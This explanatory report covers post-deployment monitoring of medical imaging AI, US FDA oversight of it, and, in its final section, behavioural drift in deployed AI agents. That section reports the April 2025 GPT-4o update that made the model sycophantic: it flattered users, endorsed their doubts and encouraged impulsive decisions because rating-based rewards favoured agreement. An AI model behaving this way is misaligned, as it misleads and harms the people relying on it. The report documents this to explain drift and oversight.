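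The same bet shows why small declines take so long to establish. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, the gambler typically reaches £20 after about 70 labelled cases. If it is wrong 12% of the time, the excess error is a fifth as large, but the gambler needs about 1,400 labelled cases, twenty times as many, even with the best possible stake.

When the error rate can change over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas's test tracks its average since deployment, so a long good record dilutes a recent decline. If a model was wrong 10% of the time for two years and 20% from then on, the average would take another two years to reach 15%. Their remedy is to start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee then becomes a minimum average time to a false alarm, which is 100 months if a new test starts each month and each has a 1% false alarm rate.

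### Human readers as a second series

All of these tests need labels or a substitute for them. In breast screening, the quickest substitute is the decisions of the human reader, who sees the same images as the model. A clinic can chart the difference between the model's recall rate and the reader's, instead of the model's rate alone. If more women with suspicious lumps attend, both rates rise, and the difference changes less than the model's rate does.

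Human readers' performance can drift too. Kelly and colleagues report that at one service in the London deployment, the first readers' recall rate rose from 3.8% to 4.7% within about eight weeks. That would have narrowed the gap between the readers and the model by 0.9 percentage points even if the model had not changed.

Hospitals can also track how often the model and the radiologist disagree. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists gives an invented example in which disagreement about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, prompting a review of the affected cases. The college says a hospital may not need to settle who was right each time to detect a trend, provided it always counts disagreements in the same way.

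This comparison isn't possible if the model works alone. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists should then report a random sample of the X-rays the model has called normal. The sample has to be random because doctors would otherwise recheck mainly the X-rays of patients who came back ill.

### Radiology reports read by language models

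Radiologists usually write in their reports whether the disease is present, and a language model can turn thousands of these reports into labels. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried this with nine language models and the reports on 29,766 head CT scans from 14 hospitals. A commercial bleed detector had processed all the scans.

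Two radiologists read 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones where the language models and the detector disagreed. They found 236, or 14%, too ambiguous or incomplete to tell whether there was a bleed. On the rest, the best language model found 85% of the bleeds described in the reports, and it was right about 78% of the bleeds it flagged. Some errors came from the instructions, which led several models to count scalp bruises as bleeding inside the skull.

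The detector's measured performance also depended on which language models supplied the labels. On the same scans, the same detector scored 0.571 when all nine models voted and 0.522 when GPT-4o supplied the labels alone, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If a hospital replaced its labelling model mid-year, the chart could show a decline that never happened.

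When a disease is rare, even a few wrong labels can make a detector seem much less sensitive than it is, a problem that *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) examines. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed and the detector finds 45 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. A language model labels all 50 correctly but also labels 19 of the 950 healthy scans as bleeds. If the detector flags only one of those 19, it will seem to have found 46 of 69 bleeds, a sensitivity of 67%.

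A small number of expert labels can correct this. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's test this way. Suppose a product is wrong on 12% of 5,000 scans, according to a language model's labels. On 200 other scans that experts have also labelled, the product is wrong 11% of the time by the language model's labels and 9% by the experts'. The language model overstates the error rate by 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 10%. The limit on false alarms holds even if the language model's labels are poor, although poor labels won't speed up detection much. The method needs some expert labels in every period, from a representative sample of cases.

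### Cancer records and the number of cases

The most reliable labels in screening come from records of later cancers, but these records are slow to arrive and sometimes incomplete. Kelly and colleagues found that local databases could lack some cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, so they looked up each service's reported rate of these cancers in a national system and added cases to match it.

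Late labels also change what "sensitivity" means. Google's model had a sensitivity of 91.3% when the team counted only cancers found at the original screening, but 54.1% when they added cancers diagnosed over the following 39 months. Every point on a monitoring chart therefore needs the same length of follow-up. If a clinic plotted last month's results, which have only early labels, alongside three-year-old results with complete labels, it would see a large improvement that wasn't real.

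Kelly and colleagues estimate that a service needs 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each subgroup of women, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, to know the sensitivity to within 5 points. The number of cancers fits the usual formula for a 95% margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and 150 cancers, the margin of error is 4.8 points. However, the number of examinations looks too low, because the five services in the study found about 8 cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, finding 150 to 200 cancers would take 19,000 to 25,000 examinations.

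Grampian found 450 cancers in three years. At that pace, the whole service would need a year to find 150, and an average machine would need five years. To detect a decline, the service would have to compare two such periods, which raises the margin of error to about 7 points. A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% could easily go unproven.

Specificity is much easier to measure because nearly everyone screened is healthy. With 10,000 healthy women, the margin of error for a specificity of 95% is 0.4 percentage points. A screening service can therefore detect a rise in unnecessary recalls within months, but it might need years to show that the model was missing more cancers while recalling the same number of women. Pooling results from many hospitals would shorten that time, though it could hide a fault that affects only one type of machine.

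### When the model alters its own evidence

Doctors act on a model's output, which changes the data later used to judge it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors treat the patients it flags and the treatment works, the predicted crisis doesn't happen. Suppose the model correctly gives 100 patients a 60% risk each, and treatment prevents half of the crises. Only 30 occur, so the model seems to have predicted twice the true risk. If the hospital then recalibrated the model to predict 30%, doctors might treat fewer of these patients, and more would have a crisis.

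*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that the bias grows as the model becomes more useful. Hospitals could withhold the model's output for randomly chosen patients and measure performance on them, but once doctors rely on the tool, this may put those patients at risk. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) discusses another approach, judging the model only on patients who received standard care. But doctors had reasons for not giving those patients extra treatment, so those patients may differ from the others.

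An imaging model can affect who gets a diagnosis. In the GEMINI evaluation in Grampian, extra reviews prompted by the model, Mia, found cancers in 11 women. A cancer that both Mia and the readers missed would not be labelled until much later, so early data make the model look better than it is.

Radiologists' reports, which language models turn into labels, have a similar bias. Flanders and colleagues acknowledge that the radiologists in their study could see the detector's result before writing their reports. If radiologists came to trust a product more each year, they would disagree with it less, and the chart would improve even if the product was getting worse. The safest comparison is with readers who haven't seen the output, as in GEMINI's first two readings.

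### After an alarm

When an alarm shows that a number has moved, someone must find out why. Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026), in *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology*, recommend several levels of escalation and an investigation that separates faults in the model from faults in the data or the surrounding computer systems. In their example, a scanner receives a software update in week 6, and the scores pass the limit in week 7. In week 8, the hospital pauses the AI and reverses part of the change. By week 10, after repairs and retesting, the scores are back to normal.

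Dolin and colleagues propose a statistical version of the same investigation. If their two tests show that the data have changed and that performance has fallen too far, the hospital identifies the patients most affected and collects labels for that group. It can then use those labels to recalibrate the model.

The Royal College of Radiologists gives UK hospitals more practical advice:

- Contact the supplier, who may need to recalibrate, retrain or upgrade the model.
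- Report any incident that harmed or nearly harmed a patient through the hospital's own system and the medicines regulator's Yellow Card scheme.
- Discuss errors at the department's regular learning and governance meetings, and share audit results with other hospitals that use the same product.
- Depending on the risk, check more cases or suspend the product until the review is finished.

The college leaves the limits for each step to the hospital. This is reasonable, since a missed brain bleed is more urgent than a slightly wrong organ volume, but it means two hospitals with the same product and the same drift may respond differently.

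It also recommends comparing results from before and after an update. In one of its case studies, a hospital ran the old and new versions of a lung nodule tool on the same scans. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients their size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up. A hospital that keeps a fixed set of scans can repeat this check after any alarm. If the model's results on those scans haven't changed, the cause is probably in the new images or the patients.

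Switching the product off is not always safe. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* warns that a tool that moves urgent cases to the front of the queue may be protecting patients even when it works imperfectly. The hospital should check that the fallback works before disabling the tool.

Cook and colleagues describe alarms at Mayo Clinic for two algorithms whose weekly scan counts dropped to zero. In one case, staff had changed the description attached to an MRI series, so the scans no longer reached the algorithm, and technicians ran it by hand until the routing rules were updated. In the other, a change to the computer systems had cut off the algorithm, and the hospital retired it because another model already did the same job. Both were sudden failures that a simple count could reveal, so they are little evidence of how well the team would detect a slow decline.

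Figures on how many hospitals monitor their AI are hard to find. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment, but that is a share of products, not hospitals. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring often consists of informal user feedback, occasional audits and adverse event reports. In 2019, Mayo Clinic set up its team for deploying imaging algorithms, which began monitoring them in earnest in spring 2024.

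## Who must monitor a medical AI product after it is sold?

Mayo Clinic runs its own imaging algorithms and employs a team to monitor them. When a hospital buys AI from a company instead, either the hospital or the company could monitor it. US law puts most of the duties on the company, but many of them begin only when someone notices a problem.

### What clearance shows

US law sorts medical devices into three classes, as a notice in the Federal Register (2025) explains. Class I devices must follow only general rules, and class III devices need full approval before sale. For class II, which includes much radiology AI, the FDA can add "special controls" such as performance standards, patient registries or surveillance after sale.

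Before selling most class II devices, a company must file a premarket notification, usually called a 510(k) after the section of the law that requires it. The company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, which broadly means that it has the same purpose and is as safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it clears the product. More than 96% of AI devices reached the market this way, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

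Most of these products did not need a clinical study. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices authorized by December 5, 2025 to a registered prospective trial. Only three devices had a study of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

Regulators clear a product based on the evidence available before sale, which can't show how the product will respond to scanner software developed later.

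### Complaints, event reports and recalls

After clearance, a maker must run a quality management system, handle complaints, report adverse events and manage recalls. The radiology AI company Harrison.ai lists these duties in *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI* (2025).

A maker has to record complaints and decide which ones to investigate. It generally has 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but they can choose whether to report malfunctions. In a recall, the maker corrects the product or removes it from use. For software, this often means installing a new version.

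The FDA keeps event reports in its MAUDE database. Suppose an American clinic had been acting on an AI product's results when a software update tripled the product's recall rate, as happened to Mia in the Grampian study. The clinic would have called back hundreds of healthy women for tests. With no injury and no obvious malfunction, it might have had nothing it was required to report. Aguilar (2026) reports in *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*, a newsletter from the health news site STAT, that the FDA has acknowledged that false positives don't appear as adverse events.

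Missed disease is also easy to overlook. The American College of Radiology (2026) describes MAUDE as a passive system that depends on complaints. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI rarely stops work to file one and just writes the correct finding in the patient's report.

Even a careful radiologist could not recognize drift from single cases. If a model is wrong on 50 of every 1,000 scans and drift raises that to 80, the extra 30 errors may look just like the usual ones. MAUDE, the FDA's database of device problem reports, can't reveal the increase either, because it doesn't record how many scans each product has processed.

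The American Hospital Association points out that the reporting form has categories for malfunction, injury and death, but none for risks specific to AI. It suggests adding fields for an algorithm's stability and for differences between its training data and the hospital's patients. These fields would make reports more useful, but someone would still have to notice a problem before reporting it.

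Recalls depend on the same kind of discovery. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) quotes Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, who led a study of recalled AI devices, as saying that the "vast majority" of them had not been through clinical trials. This alone does not show that trials prevent recalls, because most AI devices that stayed on the market had no trials either.

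### Permission to change a product

A predetermined change control plan lists the changes the maker intends to make, the tests each must pass, and the risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can make those changes without filing another 510(k). The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA offers new draft guidance to developers of AI-enabled medical devices*.

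Such a plan could help with scanner shift. A maker might get permission in advance to set a new threshold for each new version of a mammography machine's software, provided the threshold passed certain tests. Kheiron, which makes Mia, used essentially this remedy in Grampian. But someone would first have to discover that the old threshold no longer worked, and the AI maker's plan does not bind the company that updates the mammography machine.

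A planned change can also cause problems. The calcium-scoring update in Cleveland came under one of these plans, and the hospital's radiologists had to discover the drop in scores themselves.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle, from design to maintenance. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the draft recommends how and when a company applying to sell a device should describe its plans for monitoring performance. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society reported that the two main industry associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, objected that the draft focused on complex AI and neglected simpler devices.

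The guidance is still a draft. MedTech Dive reported that for fiscal 2026, the FDA put it on a list of documents to finish if resources allowed. The agency has since moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version will contain recommendations, which don't bind companies as a regulation would.

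### Everyone favours monitoring by someone else

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use and how to "detect, assess, and mitigate performance changes over time" (FDA, 2025). Medical Device Network explained that many AI devices had been tested mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists other topics in the request, including data sources and what should trigger a reassessment.

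The FDA received more than 100 comments. AdvaMed said that existing quality rules provided "robust mechanisms" for surveillance and that duplicating them could harm both safety and innovation, MedTech Dive reported. MDMA wanted special monitoring only in special circumstances. It argued that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may carry less risk and may not need monitoring after sale.

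The Grampian study is direct evidence against that argument, because nobody had changed Mia. Locking a model removes one cause of drift, but changes in scanners, patients and medical practice can still affect its performance.

Hospitals wanted monitoring but thought the sellers should do it. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organizations, said that many AI systems are too opaque for a hospital to find their flaws. It asked for standards for what sellers should measure, when they should investigate further and what they should tell users. It also warned that rural hospitals and others with few resources may not have the staff to monitor AI, and said this had kept many of them from adopting it. The American College of Surgeons also wanted the sellers to take responsibility.

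The hospitals' argument is only partly right. A clinic can see a model's recall rate jump without understanding the model's internals, but a small hospital doesn't have the staff or enough cases to monitor the model.

Patients asked for openness and broader measures of harm. Andrea Downing, who leads the patient group Light Collective, wrote that people experience an AI error as extra visits, extra tests or confusion about why their care has changed. A rise in false positives would likely have these effects, which Downing said the usual measures rarely capture.

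Some people outside the industry who favour lighter rules also see a need for monitoring. In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper from the think tank Paragon Health Institute, Coleman (2025) argues that testing before sale is still necessary but not sufficient, because some problems take time to appear.

### Harrison.ai's proposed exchange

The main dispute began on October 22, 2025, when Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt some radiology AI from new 510(k)s. The petition covered software that detects possible disease, helps diagnose it, or moves urgent cases up the queue. These categories made up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices.

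A company could have used the exemption if it had already obtained at least one clearance in a relevant category. It would then have had to monitor the new product after sale, let users export the product's results, put the instructions in the software, and sell only to sites that trained their users. Its existing duties, such as reporting adverse events, would have continued.

In January 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government had already proposed lifting the 510(k) requirement for broad classes of radiology AI, but the Biden administration dropped the plan, AuntMinnie reported.

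Harrison.ai's main argument was that American patients were missing out. Its chest X-ray product can identify 124 findings abroad but is authorized for only five in the United States, according to *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion piece in RealClearHealth. The same piece cites a review in which 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the European Union and 8% in the United States. Harrison.ai adds in its blog post *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that the country could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033.

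Americans have fewer products to choose from, according to these figures, but the figures do not measure whether patients elsewhere are healthier as a result. Lunde's count suggests that hardly anyone has checked.

The American Hospital Association supported part of the idea. A month before the FDA published the petition, it told the agency that the 510(k) process limits how many uses a company can seek at once, and suggested that companies could file fewer applications if they submitted detailed monitoring plans. Under that version, the FDA would presumably still see the plan before the product went on sale.

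The petition would also have appealed to anyone worried about drift, because it would have made monitoring a legal condition of sale for some products. But companies could still have used the ordinary 510(k) route, with its existing controls. They could therefore have chosen between FDA review and the new monitoring duty, and the petition would not have required both for any product.

### What radiologists asked for

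The American College of Radiology, which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, neither endorsed the petition nor asked the FDA to reject it. It made ten recommendations in case the FDA granted the exemption. Several concerned monitoring:

- Makers should take part in an independent national registry that compares each hospital's results with national benchmarks, and should sell exempt products only to sites that contractually agree to join.
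- The public should be able to read a summary of each product, its monitoring plan and the results.
- The FDA should audit makers' monitoring, partly at random, and open a reporting channel separate from MAUDE.
- An earlier clearance should count only if it involved similar technology, the same kind of scan and a related medical use.
- The FDA should review the exemption periodically and be ready to withdraw it.

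The college also proposed using device master files more widely. In these files, a company gives the FDA confidential technical information outside an application. The FDA could then examine the evidence for an exempt product without first starting an inspection.

The college has an interest in one of these recommendations, because it runs Assess-AI, a registry of the kind it wanted makers to join. The proposal may still be sound, but the FDA would need to ensure that other registries could compete and that the college did not set the terms alone. The requirement could also stop small hospitals that couldn't afford to take part from buying exempt products.

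The college's members also objected to the exchange for a more basic reason, because they feared it would shift the work of ensuring safety from the FDA and the makers to hospitals and radiologists, who receive no dedicated payment for it.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition. In its letter, RSNA warned that radiology AI can fail silently, causing missed findings or delayed diagnoses without visibly malfunctioning. It also argued that success with one product does not guarantee success with another, since mammograms and lung CT scans look different and involve different kinds of error. Because surveillance after sale is still underdeveloped, RSNA said, removing the 510(k) requirement would leave almost no systematic, independent check.

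RSNA did not defend the present system as it stands. It said that many models must stay locked after clearance even when an update would keep them accurate, and it wanted change control plans to become mandatory and stronger. It also asked for:

- a way for hospitals as well as makers to report changes in performance directly to the FDA
- a detailed history of every change to a product
- long-term access to earlier versions, so that a hospital can compare them

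The last request would have helped in Cleveland, where returning to the earlier version of the calcium tool was not automatic. RSNA also argued that makers can't monitor everything alone, because a radiology department may run several companies' products at once and a single maker might not see how they affect one another.

### The refusal

By law, the exemption would have taken effect automatically around April 20, 2026, if the FDA had not answered the petition within 180 days of receiving it. The FDA denied the petition on April 1. It had received more than 45 comments, most of them opposed to the petition, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

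In its 16-page letter, the FDA rejected the idea that one clearance proves a company's competence, saying that a 510(k) "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient in" the processes behind the cleared device, let alone those needed for future ones. It also said that detecting a suspicious area and scoring how suspicious it is are different tasks that need different tests.

The disagreement most relevant to silent drift was over whether users could readily detect changes that affect safety before they caused harm, which is one factor the FDA considers before exempting a device. Harrison.ai said in its petition that radiologists could detect such changes by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA replied that the patient's true condition may not be known before an AI error leads to a wrong diagnosis. In screening mammography, a physician often can't tell a true positive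 from a false one without a biopsy.

The FDA is right about individual cases. A hospital can detect a jump in its recall rate without any biopsies, as in Grampian, but only if it tracks the rate. Even then, the rate might not reveal missed cancers.

The FDA also objected that the petition would have let makers assess their own products' risk and choose the response, with no mechanism for the FDA to evaluate their monitoring plans. The agency called this "neither consistent with the statute nor in the best interest of public health", Aguilar reports. This objection seems easier to address than the others. A revised petition could have required the FDA to review each plan, or included the public summaries and audits that the American College of Radiology wanted.

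Harrison.ai had argued that few adverse events were on record for these devices. The FDA answered that event reports leave out failures such as false positives, and that its own review may be one reason for the low numbers. If event reports are too incomplete to show that exempt products would be safe, they also can't show that cleared products are still working well, which is a weakness in the system the FDA kept.

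The FDA said it had put every 510(k) filed under one product code over several years on hold, each time partly because of problems with the test methods or results. Many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software. The FDA took the holds as evidence that experienced companies still need review, while Harrison.ai took them as a sign that the agency's demands may be unreasonable. The FDA's statement combines poor test results, which would support its own reading, with disputes over study design, which might support Harrison.ai's.

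The FDA suggested that companies use change control plans to achieve some of what the petition sought. Harrison.ai replied that these plans don't solve its main problem, which is the amount of evidence the FDA wants for a product that detects many findings. The company wants the agency to rely less on studies in which several radiologists read the same cases with and without the AI, and more on tests of the software alone.

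Aguilar also notes that the new head of the FDA's digital health centre had once worked for a Harrison.ai subsidiary. The refusal was still thorough, even though the administration had told the agency to remove barriers to medical AI.

### Generative AI raises the question again

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images, such as software that drafts a radiologist's report (FDA, 2026). *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the FDA paper is neither draft nor final guidance and contains 26 questions for the public.

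According to a summary by the law firm Katten (2026), the FDA proposes judging risk by how much a product matters to the patient's care and how independently it acts, and outlines a test of competence before sale. The test is loosely modelled on how physicians train, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Another law firm, Covington (2026), notes that monitoring requirements could increase with a product's risk, but that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions count as medical devices.

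The paper also raises a problem similar to scanner shift. A company may build its product on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that often comes from another developer. If that developer changes the model, the product's output could change even if the company selling it has changed nothing. Katten says companies may therefore need to monitor the foundation model as well as their own.

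The FDA received more than 500 comments, with competing views on how to regulate these products, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. The agency has also made draft guidance on generative AI a priority for fiscal 2027.

The FDA is also paying for research on how to test such products. Pennic (2026), in *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*, describes a contract under which Cognita Imaging will develop a panel of language models to evaluate AI-written reports on a million exams. If the FDA or hospitals later used such a panel for monitoring, they would have to keep the same models in it or measure the effect of replacing them, as with the language models that label radiology reports.

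### The ECRI contract

In November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the healthcare safety nonprofit ECRI, said the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use. He was looking for US hospitals to take part but did not give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of participants, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI (2026) confirmed the contract in a press release on December 3.

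*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, a physician's blog post (Yesil, 2026), describes a nationwide surveillance system, an advisory group of hospitals that ECRI will recruit until March 2027, and an analysis of more than 12 months of data. ECRI would publish the results in reports and on interactive dashboards. These details need confirmation from ECRI or the FDA.

If they are right, the project could reveal sudden changes such as the one in Grampian, particularly if it records scanner software versions. A year or so of data would be much weaker evidence about slow decline. Hospitals that volunteer may also be better at monitoring than other hospitals, so their results could make AI products look more reliable than they are elsewhere.

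ECRI also has a voluntary network through which hospitals and clinicians can report AI errors. In August 2026, it asked for reports of any incident in which AI may have contributed to an error or put patients at risk. That covers more than hospitals must report to the FDA. ECRI investigates and shares its findings with whoever sent the report. But like MAUDE, the network depends on people recognizing a problem in a single case.

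### Makers, hospitals or registries?

Each candidate for the job has something the others need.

| | What it has | What it lacks | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Knowledge of the model and customers at many sites | Most patients' diagnoses | Recalibrate, retrain or recall the product |
| Hospital | Images, scanner details and diagnoses | The model's internals and, often, enough cases or staff | Stop using the product |
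| Registry | Comparable results from many hospitals | Data from hospitals that don't join | Warn hospitals, makers and the FDA |
| FDA | Applications and event reports | Routine data on performance | Require surveillance or, in serious cases, a recall |

Makers should arguably monitor their products because they know them best and profit from them. One team at a company could also serve hundreds of hospitals, which would otherwise each need their own team. But a company has a commercial reason to choose measures that make its product look good, and it may not hear about a scanner update unless the hospital mentions it.

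Hospitals hold the data needed to explain a shift. In Grampian, the health service had the image headers and the diagnoses, but only Kheiron could use them to calculate a new threshold for Mia. A contract that named a contact on each side and required both to share information about updates would have taken little effort and might have saved months.

A registry's main advantage is that it can pool cases from many machines. An average Grampian machine would take five years to find 150 cancers, while a hundred similar machines on the same software version would take less than three weeks. Pooling could hide a fault in one type of machine, so the registry would have to record the machine and software version for each scan. The American College of Radiology asked for separate results by technical subgroup.

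It is less clear who would pay. Without dedicated payment, the college expects small practices to rely on what the makers tell them. If the FDA put the cost on makers, hospitals would probably still pay part of it, since the American Hospital Association says companies often pass on their application fees through higher prices. The association has suggested government grants and training for hospitals that can't afford the work. The ECRI contract is also publicly funded, but there is no sign yet that it will pay for monitoring at every hospital.

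A sensible division would hold makers responsible for monitoring and repairing their products, hospitals for reporting equipment changes and sharing results, and registries for checking the makers' figures. The FDA can already impose surveillance and registries as special controls on class II devices. RSNA thinks Congress should also give the agency explicit authority over continuous monitoring and drift reporting.

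Even with good data, someone must be able to stop the product. Schabacker urged hospitals to decide, before they introduce an AI device, who can override it, who can suspend it across a department and who can put it back into use. A registry cannot do any of these things, and a maker may need days to investigate, so the hospital will usually have to make the decision on the day an alarm goes off.

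## How does the behaviour of deployed AI agents change without notice?

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o during the model's first year in ChatGPT, each aimed at its personality or helpfulness, without changing its name. A hospital can usually find out which version of an imaging model it runs, but someone who uses a general-purpose agent may know only the product's name.

Behavioural drift is a change over time in how an agent acts on comparable tasks. It can come with a new version, which gives customers a new name or date to look for. It can also happen under an unchanged version name, as in most of the incidents that developers have publicly explained, or within one long session, as the agent's record of its earlier steps grows and the software shortens it.

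### New weights

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), an early and widely read study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. It initially reported that the model's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of its programs that ran without editing had fallen from 52% to 10%.

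The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of ability. Every number in the first test was prime. The March version called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite, so neither was checking whether numbers were prime. In a revised test that included composite numbers, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The June programs often failed because the model had added formatting marks around the code, which the researchers ran as part of the program.

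The objection is right about ability, but a company whose software ran GPT-4's code directly would still have found in June that the software no longer worked.

The best-documented case of a model's weights changing while its name stayed the same is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training makes a model more likely to give answers that reward signals rate highly. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

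OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good before the launch, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some staff who tried it by hand said it felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive results. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy, and the user trial was a poor substitute because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the problem.

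By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the old weights on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was therefore in general use for about four days, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

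### Faults in the serving system

The servers that run a model can also introduce errors while the weights stay the same. Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers. The table is based on the company's account, McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

| Fault | Dates | Effect |
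|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | August 5 to September 4, with the last fixes on September 18 | Affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting on servers with Google chips | August 25 to September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code |
| A compiler fault on Google chips | August 25 to September 4 for one model and September 12 for another | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out of consideration |

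The compiler fault was the hardest to find. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and the software picks from the most likely ones. The model calculated these probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, converted some steps to 32-bit numbers for speed, so the most likely word could differ between steps. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for one symptom. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but removing it exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

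Anthropic's benchmarks and safety tests did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints jumped on August 29, when a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers sent many more to the wrong ones, but nobody connected the two events at first. Detailed reports from users helped isolate the faults, according to *Model output quality* (2025) on Anthropic's status page.

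The overall figures also hid how unevenly the routing fault affected people. If a request went to the wrong server, the follow-up messages probably went there too. A rate of 0.8% therefore meant several bad answers in a row for a few people and normal service for most. Over the whole period, about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one misrouted message. But the misrouting rate never rose above 0.18% for customers using Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud service, so two customers could have given conflicting reports that were both accurate.

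Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), thought the company was relying too much on evaluations and seemed to lack unit tests, which check one small piece of software against a known answer. A unit test might well have caught the stray characters, but it would have been less reliable for the compiler fault, which appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

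### Instructions and settings

Claude Code got worse again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this decline to three changes in the software around the model, not to the weights or the servers.

| Change | In force in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A lower default for how long the model reasons | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
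| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to keep text short | April 16 to April 20 | The quality of its code fell |

The first change was deliberate, and Anthropic told users about it in the product. In Anthropic's tests, the change had made results slightly worse and waits much shorter, and the company considered this a fair exchange until users disagreed. Most users never changed the setting themselves, even after Anthropic made it more prominent.

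The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that at each step the model can see why it made its earlier edits. When a user came back to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the old reasoning once to save time and money. Instead, it deleted all but the latest piece at every later step, so the agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause.

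The third change added an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 words in the final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests while removing the model's instructions line by line, and one test showed a drop of 3%.

The three changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, erratic decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Many of its staff were also using different builds of the program than customers were (InfoQ, 2026).

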